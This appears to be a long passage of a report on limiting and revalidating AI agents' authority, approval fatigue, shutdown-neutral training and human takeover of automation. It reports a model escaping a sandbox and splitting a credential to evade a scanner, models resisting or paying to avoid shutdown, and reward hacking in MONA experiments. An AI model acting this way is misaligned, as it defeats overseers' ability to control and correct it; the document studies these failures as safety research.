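effective authority = *F*(ceiling, current state, eligible evidence, supported claims, policy)

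The current state covers the model and its tools, the services it relies on, outside conditions, the people supervising it and its recent behavior. Evidence, such as a test result, is eligible only if it is both valid and applicable. A test result can remain valid, as a sound record of that test, but stop being applicable because conditions now differ from those in the test. Eligible evidence supports claims about the agent, and the company applies its policy to turn those claims into permissions, which can never exceed the ceiling.

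Shajari's main example is a trading agent that a company has tested in calm markets. When prices start to swing wildly, the test results don't cover the new conditions, even though the agent hasn't changed. The software can then cut the agent's position limits, require a person to approve each trade or restrict the agent to recommendations. If the market calms down or the agent passes a new test, the agent can regain its authority.

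For the invoice agent, the more likely trigger is a new model. If the company tested the agent in October and its supplier replaces the underlying model on 10 November, the October test no longer applies, and the agent may only propose entries until someone repeats the test. Shajari treats changes to an agent's memory, prompts or learned skills the same way when the evidence depends on them.

Every change in effective authority advances a counter called the authority epoch. If the agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41 and its authority shrinks while the order is queued, the counter moves to 42 and the component that controls access to the broker refuses the order. This resembles Kleppmann's fencing tokens, but the number rises whenever authority changes, even if no second agent takes over.

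Shajari built a trading prototype and ran scripted scenarios against a simulated broker. The agent's authority shrank and recovered with the evidence, and the software ignored irrelevant changes and rejected outdated orders. These tests show that one program follows its own rules in one field, and Shajari claims no more. The design also relies on someone listing in advance what each piece of evidence depends on. If nobody has recorded that the October test used a particular model, replacing that model won't affect the agent's authority.

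If a faulty monitor reports calm markets too soon, the trading agent regains its full powers while markets are still volatile. As with suspended missions, it would be safer to have a person approve any return of those powers.

The table applies the designs to four events in the invoice mission, assuming weekly missions and nightly AgentBound runs:

| Event | Weekly missions | AgentBound | Shajari's design |
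|---|---|---|---|
| The manager tightens a rule | Applies from the next mission | Applies from the next run | Applies once the software recalculates authority |
| The supplier replaces the model | The manager may find out at the next review | No effect unless a rule covers it | Authority shrinks if the test evidence depended on the old model |
| The agent matches the last invoice | The manager can let the mission end | Runs continue until the hard expiry | No effect unless the policy uses the invoice count |
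| The manager leaves the company | Authority ends within a week unless someone else approves | Runs continue until the hard expiry | No effect unless staff records feed into the system |

A company could combine these approaches by giving a standing delegation a hard expiry of one month, fetching the rules for every run, and reducing the agent's authority during the month if the evidence is poor. Someone would still have to decide each month whether the work should continue.

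### When the approver can no longer decide

Both review and revocation assume that someone can reach the approver and that she is able to decide. The Decentralized Identity Foundation argues that authorization systems should check this too. It uses the term *subject agency state* for whether the person behind a delegation can still authorize, redirect, revoke or confirm what the agent is doing. The draft defines five states:

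- **Normal:** the person is present and capable, and the agent follows her current instructions.
- **Temporarily unavailable:** she is away for a limited time, as on a holiday, and her earlier instructions stand.
- **Impaired:** she is present but can't reliably confirm or change her wishes. The agent may do only what she approved in advance for this situation, and the system holds any new instructions.
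- **Unresponsive:** nobody can reach her, and authority passes to someone she named beforehand.
- **Permanently incapacitated:** a qualified person has determined that she won't recover, and a legal arrangement such as a power of attorney takes full effect.

The same test applies to every person in a chain of delegation. If the manager delegates to a colleague who then falls ill, the manager's own good health is not enough to pass the test.

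The foundation wants systems to infer these states from signs such as presence, response times and departures from a person's usual behavior. This is the most doubtful part of the proposal. A manager who doesn't answer an agent's messages for two days may be ill, busy or tired of them. If the software wrongly judged her impaired, it would reject instructions she was able to give. Such a system should at least still accept an order to stop. The foundation acknowledges that the law has not settled who may make this judgment.

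A company needs fewer special arrangements because its staff records show who has left or changed jobs, and it can name a deputy for each mission who may review or revoke it. An elderly person who lives alone and has an agent pay her bills has no personnel department to keep track of such changes, so she has to choose a successor while she is well.

### Fifty missions, ten minutes each

Suppose a supervisor is responsible for 50 missions and spends ten minutes reviewing each one. A full round takes 500 minutes. Spread evenly over every day of the year, the work looks like this:

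| Time between reviews | Review time per day | Longest wait for a review after a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 day |
| 7 days | 71 minutes | 7 days |
| 30 days | 17 minutes | 30 days |
| 90 days | 6 minutes | 90 days |

If she works five days a week, weekly reviews take 100 minutes of each working day. Daily reviews would take her whole day. If a company required daily reviews without hiring anyone, the reviews would probably become much shorter. With an hour a day for reviews, she could spend 72 seconds on each mission.

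### What people do with frequent requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

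Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous permission prompt by having a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

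Anthropic sells the product and used the result to argue for *auto mode*, in which an automated check replaces most human approvals. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own code, because they were working in a made-up environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Reviewing a mission also takes longer than approving a command in the middle of other work. Even so, if fewer than one in five people catch a plainly dangerous command early in a session, a company shouldn't count on a supervisor to spot a subtle problem in her fortieth review of the day.

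People also turn off the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some commands without asking. Nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A user who does this replaces many small approvals with a standing permission, often with no end date. Frequent renewal requests could lead supervisors to do the same.

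Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Some of these rejections must be about style or method rather than safety, but they show that people engage with a request when it covers a meaningful decision. A mission review should therefore look more like a plan than a request for a single action, with the remaining work, the results so far and the access requested on one page.

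How much people will approve also depends on what is at stake. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* reports on a study in which a simulated assistant asked participants for personal data. About 95% let it share some data automatically at least once. Around 56% chose to share always for entertainment tasks, compared with 22% for finance. When the assistant asked for data unrelated to the task, the share of users who chose "always" fell from about 83% to 74%, but about 90% still gave it unneeded information in at least some scenarios.

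The researchers also trained a model to predict these choices, and it was right about 85% of the time on more than 7,000 decisions. Such a model could answer routine requests for a busy supervisor. But it learns what people tend to approve, and most of them shared unneeded data, so it can predict their choices correctly and still approve requests that should be refused.

### Reviewing risky missions more often

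The usual answer to fatigue is to ask less often about less important actions. The Decentralized Identity Foundation warns that uniform checks lead people to grant broad authority just to stop the interruptions. It wants checks to match an action's consequences.

Suppose the supervisor does daily reviews of three missions that can move large sums, weekly reviews of twelve that can make small changes, and reviews every 30 days of 35 that can only read data. If each review takes ten minutes, the three groups take an average of 30, 17 and 12 minutes a day, or 59 minutes in total. This is less time than she would spend reviewing every mission weekly, and the riskiest missions never go more than a day without a review.

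Claude Code's auto mode sorts single actions in a similar way. The agent may read files and make edits inside the project folder without a check, because people can review and reverse such edits. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow them. In the tests Anthropic published with the original design, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to go further than the user wanted.

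In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. A user might ask the agent to clean up a code change, and the classifier would treat this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Automated revalidation could make the same mistake. Software can count unmatched invoices, but it may wrongly conclude that October's approval covers December's work. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

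Risk levels can also be wrong or go out of date. A mission that only reads invoices seems safe until someone adds bank details to the files. Permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as when an agent may read customer records under one mission and send email under another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, names limiting such combinations as one of the main unsolved problems. A 30-day interval is therefore reasonable only if events such as a new model, a change of approver, access to new data or an unusual number of reversed entries trigger an earlier review.

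### OpenAI pauses a model and brings it back

In 2026, OpenAI suspended use of a model and then renewed it conditionally. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes the model, which OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods and which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group inside the company was using it under monitoring when it began to behave in ways that the existing tests had not caught.

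In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but it followed the contest's instructions, which called for a submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. A sandbox, a restricted environment meant to block outside access, blocked the submission. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and submitted its work publicly.

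In another case, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program ran. It said, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A system that checks one action at a time could approve each of these steps.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it:

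- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs.
- It added a monitor that examines the whole course of the work and can pause a session until the user has looked at it.
- It made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine if it hadn't timed out first. OpenAI restored limited internal access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

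This was a real revalidation, because OpenAI changed the model and its controls and tested them against known failures before restoring limited access. But the company judged its own work and didn't report how many situations it reran or any pass mark fixed in advance. The model also doesn't always repeat its misbehavior in a rerun, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it seems.

The suspension couldn't undo what the model had already done. OpenAI closed the GitHub submission quickly, but other contestants had seen it, and six successive record entries cited it. Some weeks after the renewal, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the possible cyber abilities of a forthcoming model as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment again. Access restored after a suspension therefore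 needs its own early review date.

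## Can an agent be trained to care about nothing after its deadline?

OpenAI's model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox so that it could submit its work. Sandboxes, expired tokens and revoked missions restrict an agent from outside without changing its objective, so an agent that gains by continuing still has a reason to look for a way around them. Some researchers want to change the objective itself, so that the agent has nothing to gain after its deadline.

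### An objective that ends

Companies train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which software scores the agent's actions with numbers called rewards and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. In a *finite-horizon objective*, only the rewards up to a fixed step *m* count:

total = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ

Suppose an agent earns 1 at each step and is due to stop at step 10. It can resist, perhaps by copying itself to another machine, which costs 2 and buys five more steps. The table compares its totals with no horizon and with a horizon at step 10:

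| What the agent does | Every step counts | Only steps 1 to 10 count |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at step 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Resists at step 10 and works until step 15 | 15 − 2 = 13 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Uses one step to write a handover, then stops at step 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Obeys an order to stop at step 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Resists that order and works until step 9 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 9 − 2 = 7 |

An agent with no horizon gains more than it loses by resisting at step 10. A horizon removes that gain, because rewards from the extra steps no longer count, and the agent still gives up 2 by resisting. Discounting, which makes later rewards worth less, doesn't have the same effect. If each step is worth 10% less than the one before, the five extra steps are still worth about 3.7 at step 10, well above the 2 the agent gives up.

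The horizon also discourages a good handover. The agent earns nothing for a step spent on its notes, so it does better to skip them. The notes might let a colleague match four more invoices the next day, but an objective that ends at step 10 doesn't count those. The designer therefore has to reward the notes before the deadline, which means someone has to judge them before anyone has tried to use them. The reward also has to be more than 1, because the agent could have earned 1 in the same step.

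The last two rows show that a horizon removes the agent's reason to resist expiry but not its reason to resist revocation. If the manager orders the agent to stop at step 4, the steps it would lose all fall before the deadline, so it still gains by resisting.

### An agent in a sealed room

An agent with a deadline may still gain from seizing control of the outside world if that raises its rewards before the deadline. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) blocks this with a locked door. Its design, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI works in episodes of *m* steps and chooses its actions to maximize the rewards left in the current episode.

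Opening the door ends the episode. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through an operator who has left the room, and by then all the rewards it tries to maximize are already fixed, so it has no incentive to seek power outside, even if it knows how to get it.

BoMAI is a mathematical design that nobody could run. It learns by comparing a vast number of possible models of the world, and its guarantees assume that the true model is among them. To ensure this, Cohen and colleagues suggest including every model that a computer could in principle calculate. A human mentor chooses the actions in some early episodes, and does so less often as BoMAI learns. If the true model is included, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

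The locked door works only if BoMAI correctly understands where its rewards come from. Its reward might be the number the operator types or whatever the computer's memory holds. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit everything BoMAI has seen. Under the second theory, it could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the memory.

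Cohen and colleagues respond by penalizing models that need a lot of memory during an episode. A model that uses *ℓ* memory cells starts with a weight proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, where *β* lies between 0 and 1. If *β* is 0.5, ten extra cells divide a model's starting weight by about a thousand. Cohen and colleagues assume that an accurate model in which outside events affect the current rewards needs more memory than the true model, because it has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as *β* approaches 0.

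A guarantee that holds only "eventually" is weak because an unknown number of risky episodes could come first. The evidence for the memory assumption is also indirect. Cohen and colleagues found that, among successful agents on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, those in larger environments used more memory.

BoMAI also earns reward for convincing the operator, whether or not its answer is right. Cohen and colleagues reply that a convincing wrong answer isn't dangerous and that people can fix the problem by trial and error. Once operators discover that an answer was wrong, they can return knowing more about the problem and ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal. This reply underestimates the risk in some cases, because a faulty design for a drug or a bridge could hurt people before anyone found the fault, even though BoMAI gained nothing from the harm.

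The room doesn't solve the problem of an early stop either. If the operator opens the door halfway through an episode, BoMAI receives zero reward for every remaining step, so it has a reason to keep the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues claim only that any power it seeks stays within the room.

### Preferences between runs of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) tries to remove an agent's reason to resist shutdown at any step. Thornley wants agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a *trajectory* is everything that happens in one run of an agent until it shuts down. Such an agent prefers matching eight invoices in a ten-step run to matching five in a run of the same length, but it has no preference between any ten-step run and any fifteen-step run.

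"Preference" here describes only behavior. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and has no preference if it chooses at random. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) point out that an agent trained to prefer early shutdown, rather than to have no preference, might behave badly on purpose to get itself shut down.

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent at work in the real world can't choose how long it will run. It can only change the odds, usually by giving something up. This is their reply to the worry that an agent that chooses at random between long and short runs might also resist shutdown at random. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, makes an agent *neutral*, meaning that it never gives anything up to shift the odds between run lengths.

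A prompt from a later experiment shows how a neutral model differs from one that maximizes its average score. A model is drafting a mayor's speech and has a 60% chance of shutdown after 60,000 steps, when the draft would score 4, and a 40% chance after 110,000 steps, when it would score 9. The average score is 6. The model can spend time changing the odds to 30% and 70%, which lowers the scores to 3 and 8 but raises the average to 6.5. A model that maximizes its average score will do this. A neutral model compares runs of the same length, and since the change makes the draft one point worse at either length, it leaves the odds alone.

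Training an agent to be neutral about how long it runs covers revocation as well as expiry, which a finite horizon can't do. It doesn't fix the handover, because if handing over earns no reward, a ten-step run that includes it scores 9, compared with 10 for a run that skips it.

### Training for neutrality

Thornley and colleagues designed a reward that penalizes an agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. They tested it on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown, and the agent plays the same grid many times without remembering earlier runs. The reward for collecting coins is:

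*λ*^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × (value collected ÷ most value available in a run of that length)

Here *i* is the number of the current run, *k* is the number of available lengths, *a* is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, and *λ* is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose *λ* is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in its first four runs. Another long run multiplies its reward by 0.81, while a short run multiplies it by 1.23. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths, and its best policy is to choose at random. Because of the division, a coin worth 4 in a long run earns no more than a coin worth 2 in a short run, if each is the most the agent could have collected in that run.

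Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether this behavior carries over to grids the agents had never seen. They measured neutrality on a scale where 1 means an even chance of either length. Agents trained with the new reward scored about 0.75, and agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0. The agents with the new reward also collected 74% of the coins available in runs of the length they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for the others. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice keeps an agent from fitting those grids too closely.

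This measure of usefulness makes the neutral agents look more useful than they are. An agent that takes the coin worth 2 in a short run gets the maximum score, even if it could have pressed the button and collected the coin worth 4.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* moves from grids to office tasks, such as writing a policy memo, and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In training, the models chose between runs of known length. The researchers then gave them 500 choices like the mayor's speech, in which they could pay to improve their odds of running longer:

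| Model | Average probability of paying, before | After | Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

The training never included choices of this kind, so the result supports Thornley's prediction that POST leads to neutrality. The models had not merely become more random, since that would have moved both probabilities toward 50%. But with a 30% probability of paying each time, Qwen would have only about a 3% chance of never paying in ten independent random choices. Having it always take its most likely choice would almost eliminate the problem in these tests.

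Llama also generalized too broadly from its training. It became less likely to change its shutdown odds even when doing so would have improved its work at both run lengths. An invoice agent with this habit might not ask for another week even when its manager would have agreed.

These tests used multiple-choice questions and small models, and no model faced a real shutdown. Cullen and colleagues plan tests in which agents use software and websites. Companies could try the method in their existing training environments by giving agents visible ways to change the length of a run, such as stopping early or asking for more time.

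### Rewarding one step at a time

Over many steps, an agent can also use its early actions to rig its later rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, addresses this by shortening the horizon to a single step. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each action for its immediate result and everything that follows. The paper's method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the reward for what follows with an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent still learns to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

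Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings:

- **Writing tests for code.** A language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that poor code could pass. With MONA, it earned less reward during training but wrote better programs, as measured by separate tests.
- **Deciding on loans.** A model summarizes an application without mentioning nationality, then decides using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model hid nationality in the tone of the summary. It described an English applicant's finances more harshly than those of a Welsh applicant with the same figures. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.
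- **Pushing boxes past a camera.** An agent should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the run. Under ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for a double reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) puts the rate of this cheating at 91.5% with ordinary training and 0% with MONA and ideal approval.

The first two settings have only two steps, and the third is a toy environment. All three also have a built-in way to cheat, so they show that MONA can block the cheating but do not show how often it would arise in ordinary work.

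The approval must not depend on what happens later. In one version of the loan test, the overseer formed its estimate by passing the summary to a fixed copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision. The trained model soon learned to write summaries that steered the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

This makes handovers harder to reward. A company might want to score an agent's handover notes by how well the next person does with them, but that would reward the agent for influencing events after its deadline. Under MONA, a reviewer would score the notes as soon as the agent wrote them. The agent could then earn a high score for notes that look complete but leave something out, much as BoMAI can earn rewards for a convincing wrong answer.

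### Short training and long-term goals

An agent trained only on rewards before a deadline may still care about what happens after it. For example, two agents could be trained on ten-step tasks, one valuing only the rewards up to step 10 and the other valuing matched invoices whenever they occur. If neither can affect what happens after step 10, they behave identically and earn the same rewards, so training can't favor either one. The difference appears only when a deployed agent can keep working past step 10.

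Farquhar and colleagues concede that although MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step cheating, a model may still cheat if it has picked up a lasting character or goals elsewhere in its training. Short-sighted training can also produce longer plans. Language models, for example, learn by predicting one fragment of text at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs.

Thornley's method has an advantage here because the agent chooses between run lengths during training, and software can detect which one it chose. Thornley has suggested that this makes neutrality easier to instill than good values, and that neutrality should carry over to new situations because it is a simple rule. Cullen and colleagues say they have not yet tested this. The experiments with Qwen and Llama are encouraging, but neither model had a strong goal of its own that conflicted with the training.

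### Harm before the deadline

An agent that cares about nothing after step 10 can still do damage at step 10. Suppose it can raise its total reward from 10 to 11 by deleting records that the accounts team will need the next morning. The harm to the team comes after the deadline, so it doesn't count against the deletion. A deadline can therefore make an agent more careless about what happens afterwards.

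Each group has a different answer. Cohen and colleagues rely on the sealed room, which isn't possible for an agent with access to company accounts. Farquhar and colleagues rely on an overseer who foresees the damage and gives the deletion a low rating, and they advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge. Thornley doesn't claim to prevent harmful actions. POST is meant to let people shut down agents that turn out to have bad goals, but someone still has to notice the problem in time.

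### Projects that outlast the horizon

Thornley and colleagues raise a related objection to building a "shutdown timer" into an agent's goals: there may be no period that is both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe. A company that wants its accounts to stay in order next year needs an agent that gives some weight to next year.

A neutral agent can invest in work that pays off only in a longer run, because it plans for every possible run length while treating the odds of each as beyond its control. Suppose it may run for 10 steps or 15, and can spend one early step on a better matching method that would earn an extra 3 points after step 10. Without the investment, it scores 10 in the 10-step run and 15 in the 15-step run. With it, it scores 9 and 17. Under the version of neutrality in Thornley's theory, the agent compares the sums, 25 and 26, and makes the investment. An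 agent that cares only about the first 10 steps would not invest, because its score over those steps would fall from 10 to 9.

MONA relies on the overseer to judge the long-term effects of the agent's actions, but the overseer's estimates need not be perfect. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the estimates in the camera test, they could still find a horizon at which the agent did the job without cheating. But the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder until it proved brilliant, so an overseer would probably have rated it poorly. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems and suggest closer monitoring first.

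In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance, and that existing arguments for the danger need more assumptions and evidence. He leaves open whether the lost performance is worth accepting. He discusses a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the models were instructed to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The resistance disappeared when researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen.

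Thorstad also suggests that an agent might prefer to stop when someone asks. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Such an agent could value its work as much as any other agent does and still give it up on request.

For an invoice agent, clear instructions and an accounting system that refuses late entries cost much less than new training, and the agent has few ways around them. The case for training is stronger for agents that can get past outside limits, as OpenAI's did. Cullen and colleagues' results suggest that neutrality may reduce performance only slightly, but they come from small grids and multiple-choice questions. Nobody has yet measured the effect on the performance of an agent that works for days.

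## Why do people find it hard to take control back?

When the invoice agent's authority ends at midnight on 31 December, someone has to deal with the 40 invoices it never matched. The finance manager has access to every record, but she hasn't reconciled an invoice herself since October. Those 40 are also likely to be the difficult ones, because the agent has already matched the rest.

Psychologists described this problem in factories and cockpits decades before AI agents existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that when designers automate a job, they leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks tend to be the hardest, and automation takes away the practice and day-to-day awareness people need to do them.

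### Skills that fade

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, where a computer handles normal operation and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator can change a setting by hand in a few actions, and the plant moves smoothly to the new level. A beginner overcorrects, so the output swings above and below the target. Physical skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching the computer may perform like a beginner. She may not be able to tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from her own corrections. She usually takes over because something is wrong, so she needs more skill than normal even though hers has faded.

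Knowledge fades in a similar way. People remember best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results, and classroom teaching can't easily replace that experience. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never have those skills.

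Even a skilled operator needs time to find out what is going on. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. By the time they took over, they had some idea of what would happen next and what they might have to do. An operator who has to act at once has very little information to go on.

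Watching the computer all day doesn't make it easier to take back control. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, people who confirm an agent's commands one after another can develop approval fatigue and stop noticing what they approve.

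Automation can also hide a fault as it develops, because the computer compensates until it no longer can. For example, if a duplicate supplier record causes a small discrepancy every week and the invoice agent corrects it, the totals look fine each Friday. The manager has no reason to investigate until the agent stops and the discrepancies return.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching it to manual, apparently because some of them wanted the practice. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to take over.

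### Losing track of the situation

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested how automation affects it. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise, and examined how people performed after it failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure.

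How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people take in less when they watch a decision than when they make it. Later research, including *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), explored levels between manual control and full automation as a way to keep people involved. A finance manager could stay involved by deciding the disputed invoices herself each week and leaving the routine ones to the agent. Endsley and Kiris's experiment used a navigation task, which is much simpler than a quarter's accounts, so it supports the general idea but can't show how many invoices she would need to decide.

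People also lose track of what the automation itself is doing. Endsley's slides for her company SA Technologies list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg as a possible example. The crew may have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. Someone who takes over from an agent likewise has to understand both the accounts and what the agent has been doing. She might know every balance but wrongly believe that the agent had only proposed entries, when it had posted them.

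### Takeover times in automated cars

Researchers have measured the return of control most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves for part of a journey. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, put 26 drivers in a simulated car at 70 mph. The drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the car until it signalled them to take over, and there was no emergency. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Those who were reading were slower, and their times varied more. The signals came only 30 to 45 seconds apart, so nobody had been away from driving for long.

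Stanton wants designers to allow for the full range of takeover times, not just the average. Eriksson warns that giving drivers about seven seconds' notice, as some studies of emergencies did, could make them swerve or brake hard on a road where nothing was wrong.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average time in each experimental condition ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which drivers saw a 60-second countdown. The table shows how the average changed when studies compared two conditions directly:

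| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| A longer period to take over instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | More than five |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | More than five |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of staying alert | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
| A visual task with free hands instead of no task | +0.29 s | More than five |
| A request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
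| A second takeover instead of a first | −1.00 s | More than five |
| A sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

Drivers who have more warning use the extra time to check their mirrors and adjust their position, so the first row isn't evidence against long warnings. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against treating a short takeover time as a goal in itself. They favour giving drivers enough time to take over and some practice at doing it.

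Nearly all of these studies used simulators, where a slow response can't hurt anyone. Some drivers never responded, and the averages leave them out. This omission matters because crashes depend more on the slowest drivers than on the typical one.

### Control without understanding

Most of these studies measure the time until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers needed more time to move their arms back to the controls than to notice and process the request. A driver who takes over in two seconds may therefore still know little about what the traffic around her is doing. Several studies in the meta-analysis found that drivers reacted quickly but dangerously, braking or steering hard, when they had little time or a heavy mental workload.

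The loss of Air France flight 447 is the best-known case of an abrupt return of control to people. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with the captain on his rest break. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the speed readings became unreliable, and the autopilot disconnected. The two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude with faulty speed readings, which neither had practiced.

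The plane was still flyable, and valid speed readings returned within about a minute. By then a co-pilot had pulled the nose up, and the plane had climbed, slowed and begun to stall, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded for almost a minute, but France's accident investigators concluded in their 2012 report that the crew never identified the stall. The plane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

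The co-pilot took the controls within seconds, but he and his colleague lacked practice in that kind of flying and didn't understand what the plane was doing. Bainbridge had expected automation to cause both problems. Other causes of the accident included the probes and the stall warning, which stopped at very low speeds and came back when the nose dropped, so the right action could seem wrong. An accountant's mistakes don't have such immediate, fatal consequences, but she can make the same kind of error if she starts correcting accounts before she knows why they look wrong.

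### Code that people didn't write

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested something close to people taking over from an AI agent. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a tic-tac-toe variant within 50 minutes. One group had an agent that edited their code directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

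The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, with at most a few lines of it in view. For some questions they had to recall what the code contained, and for others they had to say what a piece of it was for or what would happen if it changed. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the limited chatbot to help.

The students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately but understood their code much less well. The difference in understanding was more than 0.8 in Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two group averages by the typical spread of individual scores. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. The agent had summarized its changes, and the students could accept or reject each edit, so they had a chance to follow the work as it happened.

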